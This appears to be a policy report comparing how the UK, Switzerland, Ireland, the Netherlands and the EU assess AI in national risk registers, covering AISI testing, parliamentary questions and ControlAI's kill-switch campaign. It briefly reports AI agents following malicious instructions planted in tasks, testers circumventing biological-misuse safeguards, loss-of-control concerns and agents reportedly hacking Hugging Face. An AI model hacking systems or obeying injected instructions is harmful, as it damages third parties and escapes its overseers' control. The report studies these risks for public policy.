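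| Power outage | once in about 30 years | CHF 3–10 billion | about CHF 260 million |
| Earthquake | once in about 1,200 years | CHF 100–300 billion | about CHF 130 million |

A pandemic ranks first, followed by a long electricity shortage, a large influx of people seeking protection, a power outage and drought. An earthquake could do as much damage as the pandemic but ranks only eighth because it is so rare.

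An AI accident would fit into this system quite easily if officials had the numbers. If a faulty model killed 300 people and cost Swiss banks CHF 3 billion, the deaths would count as another CHF 2.2 billion, for a total of CHF 5.2 billion. Nobody has good evidence for whether to expect such a failure once in 40 years or once in 400. The expected damage would be CHF 130 million a year at the higher frequency, about the same as for the earthquake, and CHF 13 million at the lower one.

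Officials judge how plausible an attack is instead of estimating its frequency, and they plot attacks on a separate diagram. A cyber attack that used AI would therefore appear on a different diagram from an accidental AI failure, even if both disabled the same hospitals.

### Why AI isn't on the Swiss list

Switzerland's *Katalog der Gefährdungen* (BABS, 2023) gives AI and nanotechnology as examples of developments about which little was known. BABS thought that AI and computer systems that make their own decisions could create significant risks for society if people misused them or used them incorrectly. It also mentioned AI in warfare. But it judged that it was too early to say reliably what harm would follow, and how.

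They described antibiotic resistance and biodiversity loss as possible new hazards, and put AI in a less understood group. Climate change and population growth were in another group, for developments that affect many hazards at once.

The 2026 report includes a nuclear accident that the Swiss regulator expects about once in 830,000 years, too unlikely to have met the UK's earlier entry rule, so rarity can't be what kept AI off the list. The report also includes a solar storm and a radioactive "dirty bomb". BABS acknowledges that it has no experience or statistics for either and has to rely on expert estimates, so a lack of data can't be the whole explanation for leaving AI out.

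The difference seems to be that officials know how a dirty bomb causes harm. They explain in the catalogue that the causes and effects of the listed hazards are mostly well understood, so they can write a representative scenario for each. This objection to an AI entry was reasonable in 2023 but is weaker now. The Swiss report already has a scenario in which a software error shuts down a large mobile network for three days. Officials could write a similar one about a faulty AI model, although they would know less about how far the failure might spread.

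The 2026 report does mention AI as an influence on other hazards. BABS writes that AI and autonomous weapons are changing the nature of armed conflict. It also expects automated control of infrastructure to make services more resilient but to raise the risk of system-wide failures and targeted cyber attacks. The Center for Security Studies' *Trendanalyse Bevölkerungsschutz 2035* (2024), which feeds into the risk analysis, has a chapter on big data and AI. However, BABS's chart of how strongly different trends affect particular hazards lists digitalisation and autonomous robotics, but not AI as a separate trend.

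Since 2020, Swiss officials have removed a scenario in which a data centre fails and loses all its data, because they thought cloud services had made it out of date. A few months after that removal, UK officials added two entries on data infrastructure. Both decisions are defensible. Cloud companies keep copies of data in several places, so the loss of one building matters less, but more organisations now depend on the same few companies.

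The Swiss also lowered their plausibility rating for an anthrax attack because anthrax had become much harder to obtain or produce. Their explanation doesn't mention AI. British officials expect AI to help attackers mainly with knowledge, so the knowledge needed for an attack could become easier to get even as the material becomes harder to get.

The choice of hazards also affects local planning. In a 2025 survey, 24 of the 26 cantons, Switzerland's regional governments, told BABS that they used the national catalogue to choose which hazards to analyse. If the catalogue has no AI hazard, most cantons probably won't analyse one either. The next full analysis is due in 2030, but BABS says it will keep checking whether to add hazards, so it could add AI before then.

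### Ireland: AI on the list, without a score

The Irish list has 24 strategic risks in five groups. "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies" is in the technology group, along with energy security, digital exclusion, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Pandemics are in the group of risks to society, in a single entry with antimicrobial resistance and diseases that spread from animals.

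Several of the other entries, such as housing, demographic change and Ireland's mix of businesses, are not emergencies, so the government can include AI without deciding whether it is an acute or a chronic risk. But readers can't tell from the list whether officials think AI is more or less serious than, say, a housing shortage.

The previous edition of Ireland's National Risk Assessment also included AI. Hot Press' *National Risk Assessment report outlines challenges facing Ireland* (2023) describes a list of 25 risks and reports that officials thought AI could spread conspiracy theories, change jobs and create political instability. These are mostly gradual harms, like many of those in the UK's Chronic Risks Analysis.

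The way the Irish government chose the risks was also unusual. It drafted a list and asked the public to comment on it between December 2022 and February 2023, when many people were trying a chatbot for the first time after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. A public consultation can bring up worries that officials have missed, but it measures how concerned people are about a risk rather than how likely the risk is.

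The OECD's *Country case study Ireland* explains that Ireland has two separate processes that each produce a report called the National Risk Assessment. The one that lists AI comes from the office of the Taoiseach, Ireland's prime minister. The statement "Ireland's National Risk Assessment includes AI" is therefore true of that report but may not be true of the other.

### The Netherlands: a technology that strengthens other threats

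The Dutch trend analysis covers developments under ten themes, including infectious diseases, major accidents, organised crime, cyber threats and threats to critical infrastructure. It covers AI in a separate part on technology, along with space technology, quantum technology and robotics. A reader who wants to know how AI affects the risk of a cyber attack has to combine the two parts.

The network that wrote it includes the national public health institute, several research organisations and both Dutch intelligence services, the civilian AIVD and the military MIVD. The network works for the NCTV, the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security, according to Security Management's *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024*.

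In December 2024 those three agencies, the AIVD, MIVD and NCTV, published a study of AI alone, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie*. It concludes that AI "very likely" strengthens existing threats to national security. It covers disinformation, extremist propaganda, discriminatory results from AI systems, and the effects on the international legal order.

The agencies included the six national security interests and the impact criteria used in Dutch risk analysis, which could make their findings easier to score later. But, like the UK's 2023 assessment of generative AI, their main conclusion doesn't give the size of the effect.

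The formal Dutch framework is older than this work. The government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) confirms that the security strategy for 2023–2029, and the government-wide risk analysis it is based on, still apply. Both are too old to reflect what AI agents did in 2026.

Dutch officials have kept studying the subject, though. The AIVD and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure commissioned *From plausible tomorrows to prompt action on AI* (2025) from the Clingendael Institute, a research institute in The Hague that belongs to the network that writes the trend analyses. Clingendael's related list of findings, *Baseline and trajectory of AI*, warns that AI agents can plan and act independently, which makes them less predictable. It also raises concerns about hidden weaknesses in foreign models.

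The newer evidence should reach the next edition fairly easily, because the same organisations study AI and contribute to the national analysis. But accidents may get less attention, since the intelligence services focus on adversaries.

### Why the three countries differ

Governments seem to find it much easier to list AI as a risk than to measure it, so differences in method are probably the main reason they treat it differently. Irish officials can include AI by describing it, while Swiss officials need to specify an event and estimate its frequency and its cost in francs. The UK fits this pattern, since its fullest public account of AI is in the one assessment where officials gave up scoring.

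Differences in method also make ranks hard to compare between countries, even for a familiar risk. In the Swiss pandemic scenario, a quarter of the population catches the disease and 0.4% of those people die, which is about one person in 1,000. In the British scenario, about one in 80 people dies. The two countries roughly agree about likelihood. The Swiss estimate of once in 30 years is about a 16% chance over five years, which is within the UK's 5–25% band. But Swiss officials score a major event, while British officials score a reasonable worst case. An AI accident could therefore get a much lower impact score in Switzerland than in Britain just because Swiss officials had described a milder one.

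The office in charge also affects which AI risks a country lists. A prime minister's office deals with jobs, housing and public finances, so AI's effects on work fit naturally into its list. Swiss civil protection brings together the police, fire services, health services, utilities and civil defence, which can do little about automation. For the Dutch intelligence services, the obvious subject is how hostile states and extremists might use AI.

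The assessment horizon only partly explains how countries rank AI. The Swiss catalogue includes only hazards that have already happened or could appear within the next ten years. That is twice as long as the longer of the UK's two horizons, and a serious AI accident could easily happen in that time.

The Swiss report came out in 2026, but officials left AI out of the catalogue in 2023 and did the rest of the analysis between 2023 and 2025. The Irish list and the Dutch trend analysis are both from 2024. All of this work predates the incidents of summer 2026, so AI's low profile in the Swiss report, for example, is weak evidence of what Swiss officials think now.

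These explanations are hard to separate with only three countries. Ireland uses an unscored method and puts its prime minister's office in charge, and either could explain why AI has its own entry.

### The EU's missing assessment

Ireland and the Netherlands, unlike Switzerland, are EU members and so also have duties under EU law. Decision No 1313/2013/EU, the legal basis for the EU's cooperation on disasters, requires member states to assess their disaster risks and send the European Commission a summary every three years. The Commission has had guidelines for national assessments since 2010. But the Decision doesn't require countries to assess AI or use a single scoring method, so the Commission can't simply add up their scores to get a European ranking.

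In its *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (March 2025), the European Commission described EU crisis management as "mostly reactive" and acknowledged that an integrated assessment of risks, threats and their cascading effects was missing. It promised to produce one, and a later Commission progress report gave 2026 as the planned year.

The strategy takes an "all-hazards" approach, in which governments prepare for every kind of hazard together. The European Commission's *Preparedness* page lists the new assessment alongside a crisis dashboard for decision-makers and a stronger Emergency Response Coordination Centre. None of these measures is specific to AI, but all of them could apply to an AI emergency.

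Scientists examined 47 risks in a study meant to support the strategy, according to PreventionWeb's *Analysis of risks Europe is facing*, and looked at emerging risks and at unlikely events with a very high impact. A severe AI accident could belong to both groups. Political attention has been on other risks, however. EU Reporter (2026) announced a conference on the strategy's first year that would focus particularly on Russia's war against Ukraine and on wildfires.

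An EU-wide assessment would be especially useful for AI. If hospitals in 15 countries relied on the same model and it failed, each national assessor would consider only the damage at home and might reasonably rate it as moderate. An EU-wide assessor would consider the combined damage, and would also see that the 15 countries would be competing for the same engineers and for the supplier's attention.

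National governments may not want to give the Commission that role. BST Europe, a policy website, reports that preparedness is still mainly a national responsibility and that only eight member states favour a stronger EU role. Some governments also worry about the Commission overreaching, so they might withhold details that a shared assessment would need, such as which services depend on which AI companies.

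### Does the AI Act's "systemic risk" count as a ranking?

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for a class of general-purpose AI models, not for an entry in a risk register. The law presumes that a model belongs to this class if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

Like China's five levels for AI systems, the Act's category doesn't include a probability, so two models in it could have very different chances of causing a disaster. The Act also doesn't require governments to use developers' assessments in their national risk assessments, so it doesn't directly contribute to any national ranking.

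The Clingendael Institute expects that classifying AI models by computing power will soon become useless as AI improves. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation, a new model below the threshold could be more dangerous than an older one above it.

The incident reports could be more useful to risk assessors than the category, since they would provide some evidence of how often models fail and how much harm they do. But developers send these reports to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national AI regulators, so civil protection officials would have to ask for them.

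## Which public bodies assess AI risk, and how does their evidence reach the register?

Several public bodies share the assessment of AI risk for the UK's National Risk Register (NRR). The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models, other departments decide how much danger the results imply, and the Cabinet Office brings the scores together. The government has publicly explained most of these steps, but not how anyone turns a test result into a likelihood. Prime Minister Andy Burnham reorganised several of these bodies soon after the 2026 register came out, so it is now less clear who is responsible for some of the work.

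### Who decides what counts as dangerous

In January 2026 an MP asked whether the government had defined a level of dangerous capability in AI models that would trigger action. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the science department, replied that the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence managed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks between them, and that this included "defining thresholds for harm". His department did not set thresholds in areas that other departments were responsible for, according to the answer on Parallel Parliament. Narayan didn't say whether anyone had set a threshold.

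There are good reasons for this division. The Home Office, for example, knows much more about terrorists than AI researchers do. But AISI can measure what a model does without having the authority to set limits, while the departments with that authority depend on AISI for the measurements. When four departments share a job, each can also assume that another has done it.

Ministers have been vague about who coordinates this work. In December 2025, an MP asked who the science department's chief risk officer for national security was. Narayan (2025), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, did not name anyone, but said that risks went to the department's senior leaders and then to its audit and risk committee.

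On 5 March 2026, Narayan also answered a broader question about what assessment the government had made of the risks from advanced AI. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan said the government was preparing for possible "very rapid progress with transformative impacts", and pointed to the National Security Strategy and AISI's research. The answer gave no findings. Neither this answer nor that day's answer on loss of control, which named no coordinating mechanism, mentioned the science department's AI risk register, although the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis had cited it eight days earlier.

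### The AI scores that nobody outside government can see

The AI risk register is probably the closest thing the UK has to an official ranking of AI risks. The Central AI Risk Function has maintained it since 2023. In February 2024 Saqib Bhatti, then a technology minister, said it lists individual AI risks and "outlines their likelihood and impact", according to Parallel Parliament. So officials have scored AI risks in some form, even though AI has no score in the NRR or the Chronic Risks Analysis. Outsiders can't tell whether those scores use the same scales and time horizons as the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA).

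Bhatti also said that the team considers what models can do, how widely people adopt them, how companies release them, who uses them and for what, and how far existing safeguards reduce the risk (the full answer is on Parallel Parliament). This covers much more than a model test would.

The team then finds an owner for each risk elsewhere in government. An MP asked whether owners had a deadline to act once a risk was listed. Bhatti did not give one, and said that the science department was often neither the lead department nor the risk owner, as Parallel Parliament records.

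The Conservative government promised to publish the register and to begin a call for evidence in spring 2024. By that December Labour was in power, and Patrick Vallance, then science minister, said only that the government was considering "how best to engage the wider public", according to Parallel Parliament. The government doesn't appear to have published the register since.

### From a model test to a dot on the matrix

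Suppose AISI finds that a new model gives beginners much better help with growing a dangerous virus. To affect the NRR, the finding would have to pass through roughly these steps:

| Step | What the government has documented | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| AISI tests the model | broad results and trends | many results for individual models |
| AISI informs other departments | ministers say its research supports them | who receives which results, and when |
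| The risk owner reviews the CBRN entries | owners must give evidence of how AI worsens acute risks | how much a given result should change a score |
| Experts and the Cabinet Office challenge the scores | the general procedure | whether AISI staff take part |
| The new score enters the NSRA | that the NSRA exists and how it works | the assessment itself |
| The government updates the NRR | the final likelihood and impact | how much of any change was due to AI |

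The older internal method that the UK COVID-19 Inquiry published suggests that such a finding would be a valid reason to change an entry, since valid reasons included new research and a change in an attacker's capability. But the expert groups in that document covered subjects including cyber attacks, CBRN weapons, natural hazards and behavioural science, and none was specifically about AI. The government may have added one since.

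The large number of risk owners makes it harder for AISI's evidence to reach the NSRA. More than 100 owners wrote scenarios for it, according to the Royal Geographical Society's *Reinsurance approaches to inform the National Security Risk Assessment methodology review*. Chief scientific advisers and the deputy national security adviser then scrutinised the scenarios. These advisers could notice if an owner had overlooked AI. But most owners specialise in subjects like floods or fuel supply, and each would need to know that a relevant AISI test existed before using it.

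Besides AISI's work, the owner of a cyber entry can use assessments from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and MI5's new AI centre should eventually help with entries on terrorism and hostile states. The Government Office for Science has also written five scenarios for how AI might develop, which departments can use to test their policies, as Aldane (2026) reported in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*.

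Urgent warnings can take a much faster route, such as the letter AISI's directors sent to Burnham in November. A letter can change a prime minister's priorities overnight, but a risk owner would still need to work out what it meant for a particular scenario.

### The reorganisation of July 2026

Within about a week of the current register's publication, the new prime minister, Burnham, scrapped the science department and made Kanishka Narayan the first AI minister to attend Cabinet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*. Narayan said in October that Burnham gave him the seat because the government took both AI's potential and its risks seriously.

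On 24 July the government announced the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. Vallance chairs it and reports directly to Burnham. The Taskforce reports to Narayan and the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant. The Taskforce is part of a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also took over responsibility for AISI (the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026)). In August the government appointed Ollie Ilott, a former director of AISI, as the official in charge of the Taskforce (Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026)).

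This could shorten the path from a model test to the register, because AISI is now in the same organisation as the core functions of the Cabinet Office, which runs the NSRA. But the July announcement gave the Taskforce a remit of economic growth, better public services and the wider use of AI in government. It didn't mention the NSRA or the NRR.

The Taskforce has since taken on more security work. In September Jade Leung, until then AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, became AISI's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In October the government said the Taskforce was leading the wider work to make the UK resilient to AI risks.

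It isn't clear who is now responsible for the AI risk register. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to log the risks of their own AI projects and share the logs with the Central AI Risk Function, but it still lists that team under the science department. Such uncertainty is normal after a reorganisation. The crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that setting up the successor department would take a year, and that "12 months is an eternity in AI", according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

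The changes also differ from the rest of emergency planning, which is less centralised. In its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK government decided to leave each risk with a lead department, because departments know their sectors and duplicating their work at the centre would cause confusion. In a national power cut, for example, the energy department would work on restoring supply while the health department looked after hospitals. For AI, the government has put its experts at the centre but left most of the affected risks with departments. This arrangement is reasonable if the experts and departments talk to each other constantly, but the government hasn't published any procedure that requires them to.

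### What AISI can supply

AISI has more than a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). The best public example of their work is the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. It draws on two years of tests of more than 30 leading models, as the trade association techUK notes in *The release of the International AI Safety Report 2026*.

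AISI reported that models could complete about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. It also reported that its testers needed hours to get around one model's protections against biological misuse, compared with minutes for a model released six months earlier.

These results show a risk owner what models could do under controlled conditions, how fast that was changing, and whether the safeguards were improving too. But AISI doesn't estimate the chance that someone will carry out an attack on the UK within two years, which is the number the register needs. The public results are also mostly aggregated, so they are less useful for judging a particular model. And they date quickly, since models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test within a year.

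AISI relies on companies to give it early access to their models, and it can't stop a release because it isn't a regulator. In the October speech, Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate because earlier labour laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison doesn't quite fit AISI, which has the expertise but lacks a legal right of access to models like the right factory inspectors had to enter mills.

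MPs can have trouble getting access to AISI as well. In September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that a meeting requested in July had still not been confirmed after almost two months.

### The American and European counterparts

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Like AISI, it tests models for dangerous capabilities through voluntary agreements with companies. It also tests foreign models that are already public. In a September 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

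That comparison helps a company choose a model, but it doesn't estimate how often such attacks happen. The US also has no public national risk register that could include CAISI's findings.

The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers than AISI. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself, and the European Commission can fine companies that don't comply. Legal powers like these would solve AISI's problem of access, but they wouldn't ensure that evidence gets from AI specialists to emergency planners. National risk assessors would still have to ask the AI Office for what it learns.

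### How governments use the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI. The UK commissioned it, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and a secretariat inside AISI supported the work, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Countries that attended the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park have members on its advisory panel.

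Governments mainly use the International AI Safety Report as a shared account of the evidence. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), presents it as scientific information for policymakers and notes that it makes no specific policy recommendations. In Britain, the House of Lords Library used the previous edition to explain loss of control over AI to peers. It isn't clear that any government has used the report to set a risk score.

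The *International AI Safety Report* sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. It treats likelihood as essential for managing risk but can offer few estimates of it. Some experts think loss of control is implausible, while others think it is likely enough to worry about, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. For biological weapons, some of the evidence is classified, and researchers who ran or published a realistic study might break national security laws or weapons treaties.

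British risk owners should also be careful not to count the same evidence twice. Independent experts wrote the report, but its secretariat is in AISI, so agreement between the report and AISI's publications is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected bodies.

### Can a test score become a likelihood?

A model test measures only part of an attacker's capability, because the attacker also needs skills, money and sometimes materials. A more capable model therefore doesn't necessarily mean a proportionally higher risk. Estimating the risk requires at least four more pieces of information that the test doesn't provide.

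The risk of an attack depends partly on who can access the model. A dangerous ability matters less if the company keeps the model private or its safeguards hold, and more if anyone can download it. AISI's tests of safeguards provide some of the evidence on this. The intelligence agencies have to judge how many groups want to carry out such an attack. Defences vary by target, so the NCSC and the companies that run infrastructure hold the evidence on them. The consequences depend on things like how long a hospital can manage without water, which the lead department should know.

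A made-up example shows how much these steps matter. Suppose tests established that a group using a new model had a 20% chance of breaking into a water company's network. One in ten break-ins reaches the control systems, and one in five of those causes months of disruption. Each attempt then has a 0.4% chance of causing the disaster. If the attempts are independent, the likelihood over two years depends on how many groups try:

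| Groups that try | Chance of at least one disaster | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8% | 2 |
| 10 | 3.9% | 3 |
| 40 | 14.8% | 4 |

Even if AISI measured the 20% perfectly, the correct score could still be 2, 3 or 4 because of uncertainty about attackers. Halving the model's success rate would matter less than this uncertainty. With ten groups, halving it would lower the chance to about 2%, which still scores 3.

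Tests are still useful for deciding when to reassess a score. If a new model doubles the success rate, the owner of the water entry has good reason to reassess it immediately, even without knowing exactly how many groups might attack. The government could require this by deciding in advance which test results trigger a review.

Accidents need a different calculation because there are no attackers to count. An assessor would want to know how often systems fail in ordinary use, how many organisations rely on them and what happens when they stop. AISI has begun collecting some evidence on this, and in April 2026 it released a dataset of what UK companies report about their use of AI and its risks. The law firm Burges Salmon, which describes the dataset in *How do UK companies report on AI adoption, risks and harms*, points out that the figures lag because accounts published in 2026 may describe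 2025.

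## What have parliaments and campaigners asked for, and what was the answer?

Most MPs, peers and campaigners who worry about AI have asked the UK government for laws and emergency powers rather than an entry in the National Risk Register (NRR). The few direct requests for an entry have failed so far. The government has been more willing to change how it assesses risks in general, and one of those changes helps explain why AI has no score.

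### What the Lords asked for in 2021

The House of Lords set up its Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee in October 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The committee heard from 85 witnesses, took evidence on AI as one of several case studies, and read a restricted version of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). It concluded in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that the NSRA was "not rigorous enough to justify the confidence placed in it".

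Officials at the time looked two years ahead when assessing every risk. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that this gave "the wrong answer". Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute wanted assessors to consider a risk's "velocity" as well, meaning how fast it can go from unlikely to likely. None of the committee's 30 recommendations was about AI, but several would affect how officials assess it.

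The government replied in March 2022 in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*. Ministers accepted nine recommendations outright, agreed with 18 in principle, rejected one and part of another, and put off a decision on the last. Agreement in principle sometimes committed them to very little. For example, the committee wanted an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a chief risk officer, and ministers agreed with the aim but promised only to consider the office.

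On the NSRA itself, the committee got much of what it wanted:

| Request in 2021 | Reply in 2022 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks over five years, and fast-changing ones more often | up to five years where possible, with continuous updates | five years for non-malicious risks, two for malicious ones |
| Add a 15-year assessment for chronic and unlikely risks | a separate method for chronic risks | the Chronic Risks Analysis, whose AI entry has no dates |
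| Use several scenarios where a risk could take different forms | yes, if impacts and responses would differ | some risks have several, and the approach is under review |
| Include scenarios in which one failure causes others | exercises on this after the assessment | officials still score each event separately |
| Plot impact against vulnerability too | a promise to consider vulnerability more | the public matrix shows only likelihood and impact |
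| Publish everything that isn't a security risk | agreed in principle | much fuller public editions since 2023 |

The second row matters most for AI. The committee complained that the NSRA neglected chronic risks, and wanted officials to assess them over a longer period in addition to the usual assessment. The government instead moved them into a separate process and three years later published the result without scores. AI therefore ended up in the assessment that officials update least often, although the committee had wanted more frequent updates for fast-changing risks.

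The committee wanted operators of critical infrastructure to publish audited plans for keeping their services running, and it encouraged the energy regulator and the business department to make operators report near misses. Ministers rejected this recommendation outright, replying that departments already worked closely with operators and that there were established ways to report significant incidents. The recommendation also looks more relevant now. In October 2026 the government said it would explore near-miss reporting for AI agents.

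### Questions to ministers in 2026

In January 2026, peers questioned a minister about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to Westminster Brief, a Liberal Democrat peer reminded the minister that Labour's manifesto had promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. Eighteen months after the election, the government had not published a consultation. The minister replied that existing regulators were already acting and that the government did not speculate about future legislation.

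Another peer suggested a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on human embryology in the 1980s, which considered the ethics before many of the techniques existed. The minister said the AI Security Institute (AISI) already worked with other research institutes on AI's implications for society. Nobody in the exchange mentioned the risk register or asked the government how likely it thought a loss of control was.

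The most direct request for an AI entry came a month later, in the MP's question about loss-of-control scenarios. According to Parallel Parliament, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis pointed to the science department's AI risk register and said the 2025 national risk register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. He didn't explain why a loss of control would be chronic when it could begin as suddenly as a cyber attack. The July 2026 edition kept AI in the same category.

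The science department, asked a related question on the same day, gave a reason for not acting sooner on AI more generally. It said the government would legislate where needed, but "on the basis of evidence where any serious gaps exist", according to Parallel Parliament.

In April 2026, four other MPs from different parties asked for the register to include risks from the UK's lack of digital sovereignty, meaning control over the technology a country depends on. In *Calling for changes to the national risk register*, Berry (2026) explains that they wrote to the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, which runs the register, and to the chairs of two parliamentary committees that can question ministers about it.

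The July edition had eight new entries, none of them specifically about digital sovereignty. Some cover related events, such as a national disruption to data infrastructure. But a foreign company might also withdraw a service for commercial or political reasons, without any cyber attack or technical fault. The letter arrived less than three months before publication, so officials had probably already done most of the work on that edition.

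### The ten gaps

Parliament's questions became more urgent after the summer's incidents. In September the House of Commons science committee asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. It also asked what the government had concluded from the case in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

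Later that month Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Byrne's committee then heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, four AI companies, AISI and senior officials. Byrne said afterwards that the officials had admitted the government had "still not decided how or when it will act" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

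On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a report identifying ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. Four are about information. The government has no legal power to get access to models, and companies' safety claims don't have to be independently verified. Companies also don't have to produce evidence of safety before releasing a model, or to report incidents afterwards.

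The committee also found too few controls on how companies train, contain and internally use their models, no adequate power to stop a deployment, and weak safeguards for irreversible releases, and it criticised the liability rules and whistleblower protections.

The remaining gap, which the committee listed first, is that the government hasn't defined acceptable harms or thresholds for risk. The NRR's scale grades how bad a disaster would be, but it doesn't specify how large a chance of one the country should accept. This problem is older than the current concern about AI. The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee noted that the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, said in 2021 that the government needed to define its appetite for risk.

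A threshold for AI would be hard to apply without the estimates that officials have avoided. If ministers banned any model that added more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a disaster with over 1,000 deaths, somebody would have to estimate that chance for every new model. It would be easier to limit what a model can do, such as guiding a beginner through making a dangerous virus, because AISI could test for it. But ministers would still have to decide how dangerous that ability was.

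The committee asked the government for a strategy that explains how existing and new laws would work together. It also wants an international convention on AI safety and has asked for evidence on how the UK could help secure one during its G20 presidency in 2027. None of the committee's ten headings mentions the risk register, although closing the information gaps would help the officials who write it. Governments normally reply to such reports within two months, which would be by mid-January.

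### ControlAI and the "kill switch"

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, has won support from more than 125 UK lawmakers. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, says the group wants the government to recognise superintelligence as a national and global security threat. Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords leading the effort, told Ahmed that success would include formal recognition, guardrails and serious investment in British AI.

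The text that politicians sign is slightly different. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* claims that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", but it asks for the binding regulation the government promised, and the signatories haven't asked for a register entry. Formal recognition could also take many forms. For example, ministers could add a sentence to the next national security strategy without requiring anyone to write a plan.

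By 5 May 2026, 93 members of the UK Parliament and 32 members of the devolved legislatures had signed in support of ControlAI's campaign, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. The 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so they included about 7% of MPs. ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts in December 2024 and had about three people working on outreach to UK politicians. Roughly half of the politicians who met its staff, excluding existing supporters, went on to sign.

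ControlAI gained supporters quickly by the standards of British campaigns, at 94 a year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, won 246 in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. But the comparison comes from lgonza and a co-author, who chose the campaigns and disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. They also counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with companies and other supporters of the industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI.

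ControlAI's most concrete result so far is an amendment it helped draft to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. A cross-party group of MPs proposed the amendment in March 2026. It would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency, defined as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Eleven MPs co-sponsored the amendment, but the Commons had not considered it by early May.

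The amendment would also require the minister to report on the "causes and potential causes" of AI emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. This is the closest ControlAI has come to asking for an official risk assessment. Officials would have to describe how an AI emergency could start, which is a large part of writing a scenario, but they wouldn't have to estimate how likely one is.

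There has been more progress on the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's narrower request that officials also treat AI as an acute risk. The 2026 rule for risk owners partly meets this request, though there is no public evidence that the centre caused the change. The emergency powers the think tank called for in 2025 are similar to those in the amendment.

Some UK lawmakers have since gone further by calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI. Out-Law News reports that ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, and that US senator Bernie Sanders was likely to introduce one in the Senate. Ahmed reports that members of Congress from both parties had already introduced an AI Kill Switch Act by July. Judging by their titles, both US bills are about stopping AI, whereas the 2022 Act that led to RAND's study was about assessing risks.

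According to the *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), ControlAI's work led to parliamentary hearings in Canada on AI risk and superintelligence. Hearings put experts' views on the public record, but they don't require officials to assess anything.

### Would an entry change budgets and plans?

Supporters of an AI entry can point to how much depends on the NSRA. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, told the Lords committee that the NSRA was "the starting point for all our preparedness activity". In 2022 the Cabinet Office wrote that the National Situation Centre, which brings data together during a crisis, had organised its data collection around the NSRA's risks. If the NSRA included the failure of a widely used AI model, officials would have a reason to find out in advance which hospitals and banks relied on that model.

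The history of the pandemic entry is less encouraging. The government had placed pandemic influenza in its highest risk category since 2010. In 2016 it ran Exercise Cygnus, a large simulation with ministers, the NHS, prisons and local planners. The conclusion was that the UK was not ready for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. A participant told the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee that Brexit had led to a "lack of will" to act on the lessons. The government also published a biological security strategy in 2018, but only one of its 48 pages covered how to carry it out. Another witness said "very little" of it had happened by the time COVID-19 arrived.

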